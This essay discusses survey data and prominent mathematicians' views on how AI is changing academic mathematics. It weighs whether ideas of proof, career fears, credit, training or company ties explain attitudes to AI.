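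### What early-career mathematicians report

Medallists and professors have written most of the declarations and essays. Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), wanted to hear from people without secure jobs. Their paper, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, covers 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, who responded between 17 September and 8 October.

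Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives more of the results:

- 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 6.9% expected it to become easier.
- 76.5% would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on.
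- Among those who described how they use AI, 85% used it to search the literature, 54% to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs.
- 54.8% of those who rated the experience of using AI in research didn't enjoy it.

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They sent it out through colleagues and email lists, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians may have become more pessimistic since.

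Many respondents to an MIT mathematics department survey use AI despite disliking it. About 17% spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with people who do, and would gladly follow a field-wide agreement to limit it. When each person gains by using AI but many would rather nobody did, its use can spread through a whole profession without changing anyone's idea of what a proof is. The share of papers that disclose AI use is therefore weak evidence of whether mathematicians approve of it.

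In the written answers, people with similar values drew opposite conclusions. One respondent thought it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful but quit because a machine does it better. Another was excited to read AI's solutions to questions they had wondered about, but missed the struggle of finding the solutions themselves. A third spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, then watched AI immediately find a much shorter one. They have stopped doing technical proofs and turned to concepts. A fourth was relaxed because proving things first had never been their goal: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

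### Scholze, Tao, Gowers and Tsimerman

In a comment that the IMA reprinted, Scholze praised the Leiden Declaration and said that the goal of research is human understanding. He wrote, "I am pondering my mathematical ideas without use of AI," and he also tries not to read AI-written text. He compares ideas to children, who need years of care and whom he wouldn't want AI to educate. He doesn't object to all use of computers, since he asked the Lean community to check a proof he doubted.

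Tao uses AI in his own research and has encouraged others to try it. Doğan points out that Quanta Magazine called him "the evangelist for AI in mathematics", and he took part in an OpenAI event on the subject's future. Yet he and Scholze, who work in opposite ways, signed the same declaration and agree about what mathematics is for. Tao can consistently hold that AI helps people understand mathematics when they choose how to use it and harms them when companies race each other to prove famous theorems.

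Gowers also experiments with the latest models but wouldn't sign. His disagreement with the medallists does come from an idea about mathematics, since he considers problem-solving more central to it than they do. Jacob Tsimerman, whose attitude Gowers describes as very similar to his own, didn't sign either. If Tsimerman is right that machines will soon produce good conjectures and definitions, mathematicians can't protect their role by moving from solving problems to building theories.

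So these four mathematicians' views of what mathematics is for help to explain what they signed, but not whether they use AI. Four famous men can't represent a profession, however, and attitudes have also changed with events. The computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that in February Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a model having a genuinely new idea. He signed the declaration in September. AI had changed in those seven months, though his idea of proof presumably had not. Tao's forecasts also went out of date quickly. DeepTech reports that in October he expected people and AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis together by around 2050. Alpöge released the proof the next month.

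### Other explanations

The most obvious reason for young mathematicians' pessimism is fear for their careers. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI for a professor and a $40,000 grant for a postdoc. But tenured medallists, who have little reason to fear for their own salaries, also protested. Juhász admits he fears for his job but still argues for AI.

*Credit.* Brandenberger and colleagues quote a respondent whose research group showed a visitor unfinished work, done largely without AI. The visitor then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Others now avoid well-known conjectures or keep their ideas to themselves. A wish for credit is hard to tell from a love of the work, because someone whose problem a machine has solved loses both the publication and the pleasure of finding the proof. A survey could separate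 the two motives by asking whether people would still mind a machine solving their problem first if a journal promised to publish their own proof.

*Training of students.* The medallists call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and many respondents worry about their own skills. One compared a finished AI proof to a bridge between two peaks. People can cross it safely, but they never touch the valley's walls and don't learn why the bridge had to be there. Another found it hard to look for a sixth idea after AI had suggested five, and missed some obvious observations as a result. This concern doesn't depend on seeing proof as art, because engineering firms also need people who have learned the trade. This may be why the declarations attracted such varied supporters.

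*Company ties.* Some of AI's defenders, including Nguyen at Google DeepMind, work for the companies that make it. *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Ken Ono left academia for Axiom and angered many students and staff at Berkeley by telling them to "brace" for a profession that might not exist. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026) reports that a new Fields medallist left for OpenAI on the day he received his medal. We can't tell from such cases whether the job shapes the opinion or people with that opinion take the job. Gowers had free and early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him. He adds that his own interests would instead bias him against AI, since language models removed a main reason for his Cambridge group's work on how people find proofs.

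*Career stage.* In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". An established researcher can enjoy the speed, while a student may lose the small problems that would have taught them the subject and led to a first paper. Several respondents resented hearing about the value of understanding from professors with tenure. But not all senior researchers are cheerful about AI. Aaronson, a full professor, doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Since the MIT survey had no senior respondents, it can't measure how much views differ by career stage.

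*Ethics outside mathematics.* Some people refuse AI for reasons unrelated to proofs. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two successful collaborations, one that excluded AI on ethical grounds and one that relied on it. In the MIT survey, AI's effects beyond mathematics were among the few worries that respondents shared regardless of their general opinion of AI. Someone who objects to military contracts or fears human extinction may avoid AI whether they see proof writing as an art or as engineering.

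### The missing comparison

No study appears to have tested whether a mathematician's idea of proof predicts their attitude to AI. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, asks how people's views depend on their position in the profession and the economy, but does not claim to be rigorous. In November theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, drew attention to an anonymous poll in which mathematicians rate statements about AI. The poll is open only to people who have published a journal article in the past five years, which excludes many students.

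Brandenberger and colleagues came closest to linking what mathematicians enjoy with what they think of AI. They asked respondents to pick up to five favourite aspects of being in mathematics and, separately, to summarise their opinion of AI. They reported that the number of worries respondents ticked was related to their general opinion, but they did not compare that opinion with the favourite aspects. The raw data could show, for example, whether those who enjoy solving problems are more pessimistic about AI than those who enjoy learning.

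Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because people may adjust their ideals to their circumstances. A mathematician who can no longer compete with AI at proving theorems has a reason to decide that understanding had always been the goal. To find out whether the ideal came before the change in circumstances, researchers would have to survey the same people several times as AI improves, and the best time to start was before 2026.
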